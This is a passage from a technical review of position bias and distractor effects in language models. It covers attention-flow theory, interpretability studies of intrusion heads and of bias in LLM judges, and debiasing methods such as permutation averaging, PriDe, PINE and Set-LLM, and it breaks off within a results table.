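| 2 | all | 61 | 28 | 11 |
| 2 | half | 32 | 24 | 44 |
| 10 | half | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | a tenth | 30 | 19 | 50 |

When half of the signal goes through attention, the U shape disappears by the fourth layer, but when only a tenth does, it is still there after ten layers. In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) use different mathematics to reach a compatible conclusion, that neither the causal mask nor the residual path forces a U shape by itself.

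Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. Let λₜ be the share that goes through attention in layer *t*. Over infinitely many layers, later tokens keep some influence if the shares have a finite sum, but the first token ends up with all of it if the sum is infinite, as in the attention-only network. Any constant share above zero eventually leads to that collapse, so a residual connection prevents it only if the shares shrink fast enough. For real networks, which have finitely many layers, the theorem mainly shows that the total amount of mixing matters more than depth alone.

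Proofs show that, for a class of well-behaved attention weights, the causal mask shifts influence towards early tokens, while a stronger residual path shifts it towards recent ones. Positional encodings that favour nearby tokens strengthen the shift towards recent tokens.

To test the account, Herasimchyk and colleagues measured λ in every layer of ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, from the Falcon, MPT, BLOOM, Qwen and SmolLM families. They used these shares to calculate an influence profile for each model. They then measured the actual profile by finding how much a tiny change to each input token would change the probability of the predicted next token. The error is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average errors were:

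| Assumed share through attention | Average error |
|---|---|
| All | 0.62 |
| Half | 0.60 |
| Measured in each layer | 0.09 |

The half-and-half version does hardly better than ignoring residual connections, which the three-token table helps to explain. If half is kept at each layer, almost nothing is left after the 28 to 80 layers in these models. The measured shares fit better than both alternatives in all 30 combinations, though the fit varied even within a family. On the main dataset, for example, the error was 0.02 for MPT-30B and 0.15 for MPT-7B.

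An intervention gives stronger evidence than the fit. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the attention signal in six models, the influence of early and recent tokens changed in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to design alone. The calculation removed all content from the attention weights for the models with a decay mask, but used weights averaged over real texts for those with RoPE. In both groups, training had already shaped the λ values.

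### Qwen2-0.5B before and after training

In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) makes that objection and avoids the problem by starting from a network with random weights. Its attention scores are close to zero, so each token gives roughly equal weight to every token it can attend to, as in the worked example. RoPE makes no difference at this stage, because rotating a random vector produces another random vector.

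For a long text and *H* layers of attention without residual connections, the influence of a token at a fraction *x* of the way through is proportional to

(ln(1/x))^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

With one layer, every input position has the same influence on the output. With more layers, influence rises steeply towards the beginning of the input. Residual connections add a separate spike at the final token.

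Chowdhury's term for the middle of the text, a "factorial dead zone", is too strong for a complete network. In 24 layers of pure attention, a token halfway through the text would have about 10⁻²⁶ times the average influence. But residual connections also create routes that pass through only one attention layer, and those routes spread influence evenly across the text, which removes most of the dip in the middle.

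The measured effect is far milder. In an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, which has 24 layers, the most influential position in a 2,048-token input had about 100 times the influence of the least influential. The profile of influence across positions had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theoretical one, and removing RoPE hardly changed the profile. In the trained version, averaged over 200 documents, the ratio was about 1,000. GPT-2 models, which use a different positional encoding, also had a U-shaped profile before and after training.

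This is good evidence that a U shape exists before training, but weaker evidence that the trained model's U shape is left over from it, because training changed the profile in several ways. The spike at the final token spread over the last 10% to 15% of the text. When the input consisted of 300-token excerpts from different documents, the trained model also had spikes of influence at the boundaries between excerpts, while the untrained model had none. Researchers could test directly whether the U shape is inherited by flattening an untrained network's profile, training the network as usual and seeing whether the U shape came back.

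### Influence is not accuracy

These profiles describe how strongly the token at each position affects the output in ordinary text, not how often a model would find a fact placed there. Untrained Qwen2 had a shallower valley than the trained version, but it couldn't answer questions at any position. A token can also have little influence on average and still decide the answer when a question makes it relevant. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and retrieval accuracy to future work, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that one measures the other.

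Chowdhury's measure has another limitation in trained models. It tracks the sum of all the logits, but adding the same amount to every logit changes that sum without changing the model's probabilities.

The recency effect in the simple theory also falls slightly later in the prompt than the one in the experiments. A residual connection preserves the final token, which normally belongs to the question or the instructions. The last of 20 documents comes before that token, so the spike doesn't by itself explain why some models do better when the answer is in the last document.

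The small networks of Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference. Adding residual connections to the networks with RoPE increased the advantage of the first pair over the last, to 39.4 points with two layers and 43.6 with six. The residual path may have preserved the item the network was trying to match, which came at the very end, without giving special help to the eighth and last pair just before it. Networks without residual connections are also harder to train, so the comparison may partly reflect how well each network learned the task.

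Training data had an even larger effect in these networks. Wu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with a causal mask and RoPE on examples in which the correct pair always came first. Its accuracy was 56 points higher when the correct pair came first than when it came last. When the correct pair always came last in training, accuracy was 56 points higher with it last. A network with a causal mask but no positional encoding could not learn to favour the last position, and was still 20 points more accurate when the correct pair came first.

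Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve when the training answers came from both ends of the text, but not when they were evenly spread, apart from an exception in deep networks with RoPE. A network's design therefore gives it an initial bias towards early text, but training can reverse this bias if the network has enough information about position. Ordinary training text could plausibly produce a U shape too, because people often put important information at the beginning and end of what they write.

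### Whether position bias is unavoidable

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) make the strongest claim about model design. In *Bias by Necessity*, they argue that causal masking makes primacy and anchoring mathematically unavoidable. Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. They present a lemma and three theorems, tests on 12 language models and two experiments with people.

According to the lemma, each token has less "positional privilege" than the one before it. Positional privilege is the total attention a token receives from itself and all later tokens, summed over layers. To compare an earlier token *j* with a later token *k*, the proof subtracts one total from the other and cancels the attention that each receives from token *k* and later tokens. This cancellation is valid only if the two amounts are equal, which the stated assumptions do not guarantee.

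A counterexample needs only three tokens and one layer:

| | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Total received | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Token 3 has more privilege than token 2, so the lemma is false as stated. It is still true that the first token never has less privilege than the last, because the first always gives itself a weight of 1 and the last can receive at most 1. But privilege is a poor predictor of which token most affects the answer. The model predicts from token 3, which takes 70% of its content from itself, so this layer has a recency bias even though token 1 has the most privilege.

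The first theorem states that for any such model, there is some input for which rearranging the tokens changes the output. One of its assumptions is that the output depends on position, so most of the conclusion is already assumed.

*Bias by Necessity* defines primacy bias as any difference between a model's outputs for a sequence and for its reverse. This definition includes a model that always favours the last item, and one whose probabilities change by only one part in a billion, so the theorem does not establish primacy in the usual sense.

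The second theorem puts a lower limit on the information that an answer carries about an anchor. For a typical model, the paper estimates this limit as 32 layers × an average attention weight of 0.05 × 2 nats = 3.2 nats (a nat is a unit of information). A yes-or-no answer can carry at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats about anything, so 3.2 nats can't be a general minimum. Attention to the anchor makes an effect possible, but later layers can cancel or discard the information. Information about the anchor also doesn't imply a pull towards it, because an estimate that moved away would carry information too.

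The third theorem concerns the number of runs needed to remove order effects by averaging a model's output over every order of *n* items. This number is n!, which is 3.6 million for ten documents but only 24 for four answer options and 2 for a pair of answers. With a random sample of *k* orders, the typical error is at most 0.5/√k, so it is at most 0.05 with 100 runs and 0.01 with 2,500. The theorem applies only to averaging. Sorting the options alphabetically before the model receives them would make the output independent of their original order in a single run, although the model could still favour whichever option came first in the alphabet. Researchers have also redesigned attention to ignore the order of chosen parts of the input.

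### The tests on models and people

*Bias by Necessity* tested 12 models that are now old, including GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B. Each model answered 200 estimation questions, with an anchor number in one of eight background sentences. For example, models estimated the highest temperature recorded in Antarctica with an anchor of 15°F or 85°F. Among the six models with published figures, anchoring rates ranged from 38.4% to 51.2%. An exponential curve, in which earlier anchors have more effect, explained 89% of the variation, compared with 81% for a power law and 74% for a straight line.

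That is reasonable evidence of primacy in how these models responded to anchors. It doesn't show that the causal mask was responsible, because the study included no model without a causal mask for comparison. A pattern learned from human writing could produce a similar curve.

In the first human study, 289 people made eight estimates, such as the length of the Mississippi, and saw the anchor either before or after background information. Anchoring was stronger when the anchor came first. The average distance between estimate and anchor, as a fraction of the distance between true value and anchor, was 0.51 with the anchor first and 0.68 with it last.

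The paper reports this as an effect size of 0.52, within the 0.35 to 0.55 range it had derived from the theory. However, its averages and standard deviations imply an effect size of about 0.79, and its test statistic implies about 0.76. Both are above the range, so either some of the figures are wrong or the prediction failed.

The prediction was not demanding in any case. The part of the formula that comes from the language models is about 0.05, and it reaches the stated range only when multiplied by a constant of 7 to 11 taken from earlier research on human anchoring.

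In the second study, 175 people made their estimates while remembering a two-digit or six-digit number. Remembering six digits increased the extra effect of an early anchor. This effect was also larger in people with lower working memory capacity, with effect sizes of 0.61 in the lowest third and 0.24 in the highest. These results suggest that memory limits contribute to primacy in people. They help little in explaining language models, which can draw on every earlier token in their input and aren't similarly limited to a few items. People also don't always show primacy, since there was a recency effect in the Polish criminal cases.

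An unavoidable position bias can still be small. In tests by Li and colleagues, moving the useful document hardly changed GPT-5.2's accuracy in English. A bias this small would rarely matter, though it is compatible with a theorem that rules out only a bias of exactly zero.

The causal mask alone also can't explain some of the variation in larger biases. GPT-5.2 had a much wider gap on multiple-choice questions in Chinese than in English, and Claude Sonnet 4 switched from favouring the first position to favouring the second when the paint colours were unattractive. The mask was the same throughout, so these differences must come from how the trained models responded to the content.

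## Evidence from inside the models

Mathematical theory describes how information flows between positions, but it doesn't describe what a trained model does with a particular irrelevant sentence. To study that, researchers examine the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. This requires access to the model's internals, so they study open models, most of them small.

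### Probes, attribution and interventions

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. If it can predict something about new inputs, such as which of two answers people preferred, then the activations contain information about it, though the model may not use that information. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) compared the verdicts of 50 open judges with probes trained on the same judges' activations. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, while the probes agreed 84.6% of the time. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%, so the probes could have been relying on length. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels.

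*Logit attribution* divides a token's logit among the parts of the model. Each attention layer contains several *heads*, which run attention in parallel and each add a vector to the token's representation. Ignoring a rescaling step, a head's direct contribution to a token's logit is

contribution = o · u

where o is the vector the head adds at the last position and u is the vector the model uses to compute that token's logit. The calculation misses anything the head does by changing the input to later layers. In 41 judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram compared attribution with the effect of actually removing components, and the rank correlation was only 0.31. They estimate that 82% of the effect on biased verdicts was indirect.

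An *intervention* changes a component while the model runs and measures the effect on the output. Researchers can set an attention head's output to zero, replace an activation with one from another run (patching) or add a chosen vector (steering). Intervention is the only one of this section's three methods that tests causes directly. It shows that a component can change the answer, but not that the bias normally arises there.

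Interventions can also be implemented incorrectly. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examined a natural but faulty way to switch off one attention head in GPT-2 small. The method zeroes part of a layer's output after the layer has combined the outputs of its heads. The estimated effects had a correlation of 0.057 with those from a correct version, and the two versions' lists of the five most important heads had none in common. Switching off randomly chosen heads in the same way is a useful control.

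### Why irrelevant words weaken the right answer

Language models tend to repeat words from their prompts. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that any token in the prompt gains a higher logit, even a random word such as "Promotion". In Llama-3.1-8B, they identified 36 of the 1,024 attention heads as largely responsible for this on questions about capital cities. When they put "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" before a question about Nigeria's capital, Berlin and Moscow became the second and fourth most probable continuations. With the 36 heads switched off, the two cities fell to 53rd and 68th.

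This explains why wrong words become more probable, but not why the right word's logit falls. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) investigated that fall in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. In their running example, they put different texts before "The capital of Germany is" and measure the logit for "Berlin".

| Text placed before the question | Change in the logit for "Berlin" |
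|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A fall of 1.1 in Berlin's logit would cut its odds against a rival word to a third if the rival's logit stayed the same, but rivals' logits often fall too. Across many factual questions, a short irrelevant sentence lowered Llama's logit for the right answer by 1.45 on average, but lowered that answer's lead over the best competitor by only 0.28. A long irrelevant passage lowered the lead by 1.20. In Qwen2.5-7B, short irrelevant sentences raised the right answer's logit by 0.52.

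Kukreja and colleagues first checked whether the irrelevant text damaged the model's information about Germany. Transformer layers also contain MLPs, small networks that process each token separately. At the word "Germany", the MLPs add information associated with the country, and an irrelevant sentence left this information essentially unchanged. The MLPs also added associated information at irrelevant words such as "Computers".

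"Parroting heads" then copy content from the irrelevant words to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. When the researchers replaced the word a head was attending to but kept its attention fixed, the head's output shifted towards the new word. Some heads in the middle layers, which pick out possible answers in the context, are more selective. They gave about 1% of their attention to unrelated text, compared with 19% to 27% for a right answer in a matching sentence.

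The middle layers still carried much of the interference. The researchers replaced the last-position output of every attention head in those layers with the output from a run without the irrelevant text. In four of the five models, this restored 41% to 90% of the lost logit. But it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of a helpful sentence such as "Germany's capital city is Berlin", so they looked for a smaller set of heads to change.

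Each attention head's score is its attention to the irrelevant text multiplied by the fall in its direct support for the right answer, averaged over many questions. The highest-scoring heads are called *intrusion heads*. In Llama, 17 of the top 20 are in the last third of the layers.

A head's output is the sum of what it takes from each position, so the researchers could isolate the part that came from the irrelevant text. The table shows how a short irrelevant sentence changed the combined contributions of 20 intrusion heads in each model. None of these heads is also important for retrieving useful information.

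| Model | Right answer, total change | Part from the irrelevant text | Distractor words, total change | Part from the irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.29 | +0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.28 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.25 | +0.07 | +2.32 | +2.19 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 | +2.21 | +1.51 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 | +7.08 | +5.22 |

The values in the second column are close to zero. They would be large and negative if "Computers" directly suppressed "Berlin". The right answer lost support because the heads contributed less from the question itself. The irrelevant text did, however, directly promote words such as "computers".

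One reason is that a head's attention weights add up to 1, so attention to irrelevant text leaves less for everything else. In GPT-2 XL, the heads took less from both "Germany" and the words that ask for a capital. But in Llama and Mistral, nearly all of the diverted attention came from a marker at the start of the text, which isn't part of the question. In those two models and Qwen, the largest loss was in what the heads took from the last position. Lost attention to "Germany" therefore can't be the full explanation.

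The fall in support was also much smaller when the researchers compared the irrelevant sentence with neutral filler of the same length. Adding any text before the question may therefore cause part of the fall, as in the earlier experiments with blank spaces and pseudo-words.

These figures come from logit attribution, but an intervention also supports the heads' importance. After long irrelevant passages, replacing the outputs of the 20 highest-scoring heads with their outputs from the clean run restored 22.5% to 73.6% of the lost logit, depending on the model. Doing the same with random heads restored less than 4%.

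The intrusion heads seem to differ from the 36 heads that Niu and colleagues found. None of Llama's top 20 intrusion heads is among the 36, but this is weak evidence because chance would produce an average overlap of only 0.7 heads. The difference in location is better evidence, since only 3 of the 36 are in the last third of the layers. Removing the copied content from the signal that directs the intrusion heads' attention also had almost no effect, so these heads appear to read the irrelevant text directly.

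### Masking the intrusion heads

Deleting an intrusion head would also remove its remaining support for the right answer, so Kukreja and colleagues instead masked its attention to keep it from attending to the context at the last position. The blocked attention moves to the other positions. If a head gave 20% of its attention to the context, its contributions from all other positions grow by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25.

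They used factual questions to choose about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total. They then masked the same heads in four other tasks: GSM-IC, GSM-DC, HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia passages) and PubMedQA (questions about medical research). The tests used all the models except GPT-2 XL. The next table shows what percentage of the accuracy lost to distractors each intervention recovered.

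| Task | Ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked | Final activation replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3 | 28.8 | 96.7 |
| GSM-IC | 58.5 | 27.8 | 108.8 |
| HotpotQA | 48.5 | 29.5 | 85.5 |
| PubMedQA | 63.3 | 35.9 | 99.3 |
| Average | 56.9 | 30.5 | 97.6 |

On HotpotQA with eight irrelevant paragraphs, Llama's accuracy fell from 68% to 18%, and masking ten heads raised it to 47%. Masking twenty heads gave worse results because some of them also help the model use relevant information.

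Replacing the final activation means overwriting the activation at the last position with the one from a run on the clean prompt. Anyone who had the clean prompt could just use the model's answer to it, so this is a diagnostic test and not a remedy. The 97.6% is also less surprising because the researchers made the replacement only two layers before the end of the model, when most of the computation was complete.

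The 57% average is somewhat uncertain. A second calculation in the paper, limited to conditions where the researchers tried all three interventions, gives 45.3% for PubMedQA instead of 63.3%. The paper also defines recovery only where distractors lowered accuracy. With one irrelevant abstract, Pythia's accuracy on PubMedQA rose from 62% to 66%, and masking ten heads then lowered it to 57%.

The proposed mechanism may not explain all of the gain either. On factual questions, masking the ten heads raised Llama's logit for the right answer by only 0.009 after a short irrelevant sentence and 0.015 after a long passage. Both increases are tiny fractions of the loss, and it isn't clear how they would produce a 29-point gain on HotpotQA.

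When all of the context was useful, masking a set of 20 intrusion heads lowered the probability of the right answer by only about 1% to 2%, compared with 7% to 17% for masking heads that specialise in retrieval. When the prompt contained both useful and irrelevant text, applying the mask to both made the right answer less probable in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The method doesn't detect which text is irrelevant, so someone has to label it first.

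The researchers mapped these circuits in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, released between 2019 and 2024. In larger models, such as Llama-3.1-70B, they tested only replacing the final activation. Later training can change which heads are involved. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B shared 13 of its top 20 intrusion heads with the original. In the tuned version, the mask slightly lowered the logit for the right answer after long irrelevant passages.

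### Directions linked to bias in judges

Attention heads also contribute to position bias in model judges. Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the heads most strongly linked to this bias and reduced it by 33% to 54%, while removing random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others. They also found a direction for length in each judge's activations and removed it, much as Fein and colleagues did with reward models. This changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight bias the other way. Agreement with human labels did not change, so removing the length bias didn't make the judges more accurate.

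*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that score one answer at a time from 1 to 10, which rules out any effect of answer order. The researchers tested seven judges on 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. For each answer, they made favourable and unfavourable versions with the same facts, using seven kinds of cue. These included length, the claimed author, missing citations and a note about what earlier reviewers thought.

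Unfavourable cues lowered every judge's average score, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues had much less effect. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, making an answer terser lowered its score by 0.60 points on average and making it wordier raised it by about 0.16, although human raters considered the rewritten answers nearly equal in quality to the originals.

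The researchers examined activations in three of the judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. For each cue, they compared a judge's activations on the plain and altered answers and estimated a direction *v* that separates them. They then steered the judge by adding a multiple of that direction to its activation *h* in one layer:

new h = h + α v

A positive α should make the judge score a plain answer as if it contained the cue. The table shows the distance in points between the original and new score distributions for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores fell for every cue in the table.

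| Cue | Cue added to the text | Steering | Random direction, same strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor reviews | 1.66 | 3.43 | 0.31 |
| Disreputable author | 1.45 | 2.65 | 0.28 |
| Missing citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Terse wording | 0.61 | 1.46 | 0.19 |
| "Not reviewed by any human" | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.18 |

The results with random directions show that steering does more than disrupt the model. Steering had a larger effect than the written cue, but this difference is less meaningful because the researchers tuned the steering strength to produce a large shift. Steering also changed the ranking of the answers. With the direction for terse wording, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.70.

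Each direction might just represent "give a low score", especially since the researchers estimated most of them from answers whose scores had fallen by at least two points. To test this, they swapped the directions for four of the cues. Another cue's direction moved scores by 0.51 to 1.38 points on average, which was more than a random direction did but, in most cases, less than half as much as the cue's own direction did. The directions therefore have both a shared component and one specific to each cue.

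Subtracting a direction should undo the bias. Xu and colleagues tested this on answers they had not used to estimate the direction. Subtraction removed 45% to 54% of the shift in scores, while asking a language model to rewrite the answer neutrally removed 9% to 15%. They tested subtraction with reviews, citations and the claim about human review, but not with length. They conclude that the directions are sufficient to change scores, but not that the judge's bias normally works through them alone.

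The same directions can help predict when a cue will lower a score by at least a point. On three benchmarks not used in training, the predictor had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

### Predicting flips from one verdict

Researchers normally measure a judge's flip rate by running every comparison in both orders. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested whether activations from the first order could predict a flip. They ran four small judges, without thinking mode, on 534 pairs from JudgeBench. For each judge, they trained a linear probe on the activation just before the verdict. They used the swapped run only to determine whether the verdict had flipped, not as input to the probe.

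They compared it with a predictor that combined four simpler signals: the judge's stated confidence, the gap between the logits for the two verdicts, the difference in answer length, and which answer the judge chose. The judge's choice matters because a judge with a strong bias towards the second answer is more likely to flip after choosing that answer. The last three columns show AUC.

| Judge | Flip rate (%) | Simpler signals | Probe | Same kind of probe on MT-Bench |
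|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4 | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5 | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3 | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3 | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

The probes beat the simpler signals for every judge. Their advantage grew to between 0.108 and 0.126 when Shaik and colleagues compared only cases in which the judge had chosen the same answer, so the probes weren't just detecting that choice. They also worked on MT-Bench without retraining. Noise is unlikely to explain the flips, because rerunning 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed 19 to 47.

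The probe is only modestly better than guessing for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its success doesn't show why the judges flip. The activations could contain a general sign of difficulty that the judge doesn't use when choosing an answer.

Verdicts that flipped when the order was swapped were less reliable. In the first order, they matched the correct label 47% to 51% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% for stable verdicts. The figure is near 50% partly because exactly one of the two orders gives the right answer when a verdict flips, so accuracy averaged over both orders must be 50%. Stable verdicts were still wrong 31% to 40% of the time, so a low predicted risk of flipping does not mean the verdict can be trusted.

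A tester could use such a probe to run the comparison in the second order only for high-risk pairs. Shaik and colleagues did not measure how much computation this would save or how many flips it would miss. The tester would also need the judge's activations, which developers of closed models generally don't provide.

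## Methods that remove order dependence

Telling a model to ignore the order of the options does little. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the four answer letters on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points. More reliable methods run the model several times, adjust its output probabilities or alter its attention.

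### Averaging over orders

The most direct method asks the same question in every order and averages the probability that each option receives:

P(option) = (1 / number of orders) × Σ P(option, given the order)

Averaging over every possible order of the options gives a result that can't depend on the order in which they arrived. For two answers shown to a judge, this is the swap test with averaged scores. But the number of orders soon becomes too large to run them all, rising from 2 for two items to 24 for four and 3,628,800 for ten.

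Averaging over a random sample of orders takes fewer runs than averaging over all of them. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders sampled, so halving it takes four times as many runs. If an option's probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 across orders, the typical error is 0.1 for 4 orders and 0.05 for 16. An error of 0.1 matters only if the two leading options have similar probabilities.

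A different random sample of reorderings can lead to a different answer. Sorting the options alphabetically and then always applying the same reorderings prevents this, although the choice of reorderings can still affect the answer. *IJev* (2026), a method based on repeated rotation, depends on such a sorting step, and its invariance proof also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

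Rotations are a popular compromise because *n* items have only *n* rotations. Four options appear as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so each option appears in each position once and a constant preference for one position cancels out. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, illustrate this with a version of Qwen3-0.6B whose weights they had rounded heavily to save memory. When asked what would be most useful at home during a power failure, the model chose the first option in all four rotations, so it was right only once. Averaging over the rotations gave the right answer (flashlights and batteries) a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the runner-up.

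They picked that question because averaging works on it, but averaging over the rotations also raised accuracy on 1,200 questions from four tests, from 49.4% to 54.8% for the unrounded model and from 67.4% to 71.2% for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the gain came from adding the second order.

Rotating the options mostly keeps the same ones next to each other, so it can't remove every order effect. Khan and colleagues also averaged over the four rotations of the reversed list and compared the two results. The answers differed on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger, down from 42% and 28% with single orders.

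### Dividing out the preference for a label

PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, aims for some of the same benefit at little more than the cost of one run. It assumes that two factors determine the probability a model gives to a label:

P(label i) ∝ prior(label i) × P(content of the option at label i)

The prior is the model's preference for the label whatever the option says. To estimate it, PriDe rotates a question's options and averages the logarithm of each label's probability. Every option has stood at every label once, so the content adds the same amount to each average and only the prior makes them differ:

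prior(label i) ∝ exp(average over rotations of log P(label i))

Suppose a question has two options, X and Y. When X is labeled A, a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. When Y is labeled A, it gives each label 0.5. Averaging the logarithms for each label and exponentiating gives √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.632 for A and √(0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.316 for B, which rescale to a prior of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. On another question, asked only once, the model gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. Dividing these by the prior gives 0.9 and 1.2, or 43% and 57% after rescaling, so the answer changes from A to B.

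PriDe typically estimates the prior from 5% of the questions and applies it to the rest. With four options, this takes 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 times the compute of an ordinary test. On ARC, it reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across the option letters by an average of 5.6 points in 20 models and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Averaging every question over its rotations reduced the standard deviation by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but took four times the compute of an ordinary test.

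The experiments with shuffled and missing letters separated label bias from position bias, but PriDe works without separating them because its prior includes both. Removing the letters instead lowered accuracy on MMLU by an average of 2.1 points. It also increased the bias of Llama 2 13B from 7.5 to 9.6, perhaps because the model's label bias and position bias had been partly cancelling each other out.

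PriDe's weakness is that it applies the same prior to every question. Priors from one subject worked reasonably well on others, but accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different. The method also needs the model's probabilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't provide them, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled answers, which would remove the method's advantage of needing little computation.

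### Subtracting the positional part of attention

A correction for retrieved documents has to act earlier, because the answer is free text and has no labels to rebalance. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, corrected the attention itself in two models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Tulu 2. In Vicuna, they found that documents at the beginning and end of the input received the most attention, even after shuffling. They treat the attention to a document as a sum:

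attention = relevance + position bias + noise

Putting the same dummy document in each position and recording the attention it receives measures the position bias. The dummy's relevance is constant, so the differences must come from position. Subtracting the dummy's attention from that of a real document in the same position gives an estimate of the real document's relevance. Suppose the first document receives 0.09 and the tenth 0.05, while the dummy receives 0.07 in the first position and 0.01 in the tenth. The corrected values are 0.02 and 0.04, so the tenth document now ranks higher.

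The method then redistributes the model's attention while it answers. The total attention to the documents stays the same, but each document's share becomes proportional to exp(relevance / t), where *t* controls how strongly the most relevant documents dominate. Within a document, the relative attention to different tokens doesn't change.

When the useful document was in the middle of 20, it was among the three documents receiving the most attention only 21% of the time before the correction, and 68% of the time after it. Accuracy with the useful document in the middle rose by 6 to 15 points, and the corrected model did better in 22 of 24 comparisons across all positions. This is good evidence that the models could often identify the useful document but gave it too little attention.

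The correction doesn't guarantee invariance, because attention is only roughly a sum of relevance and position. It also needs extra runs for each position and access to the model's internals. Newer models may benefit less, because the useful document's position had little effect on most of those that Li and colleagues tested. However, the distractors in those tests were easy to dismiss.

### Attention that treats items as a set

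A transformer gets information about order from its causal mask and its position numbers, so guaranteeing that the order of options has no effect requires changing both. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) gives every option the same starting position. If the question occupies positions 0 to 5, for example, each option starts at 6. It also replaces the causal mask with one that lets prompt tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, but blocks attention between different options.

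The block is necessary because shared position numbers would otherwise make some inputs ambiguous. The pair "Paris is great" and "London is awful" contains the same words at the same positions as "Paris is awful" and "London is great". If every token could draw on every other, the model would have no information about which adjective belonged to which city. With the block, "great" can draw on only the city name in its own sentence.

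*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PINE, a method that needs no training. PINE keeps attention between items and makes it bidirectional. It first computes, without position numbers, how much attention each document gives to the others. It then assigns new positions using a separate order for each document, with that document last and the ones it gives more attention to closer to it. For example, if document 1 gives more attention to document 2 than to document 3, its order is 3, 2, 1.

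The importance score is the total attention divided by the document's length. In early tests, Wang and colleagues found that omitting this division replaced the position bias with a length bias.

| | Ordinary model | PINE | Set-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to other items | Earlier items only | All items | None |
| Attention within an item | Earlier tokens only | Earlier tokens only | Both directions |
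| Position numbers | Follow the input | Depend on importance | Same start for every item |
| Extra training | None | None | Fine-tuning |

Both papers prove, layer by layer, that no step uses the original order of the items, so reordering them leaves the output unchanged. However, because computers round numbers, adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. Egressy and Stühmer therefore ran their tests at 32-bit precision, which is slower than the usual 16-bit, and found no inconsistencies. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) includes the same caveat about rounding in its proof for a similar design.

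The guarantee also covers only the probabilities, so written answers can still vary if the software picks tokens at random. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) subtracts the noise floor from the flip rate to account for this variation.

Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned five models separately on four multiple-choice tests. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent. The worst-order column counts a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every order tested, and the next column gives the accuracy of a majority vote over those orders.

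| Model and test | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst order | Majority vote | Set-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, ARC | 56.3 | 26.9 | 60.2 | 65.0 |
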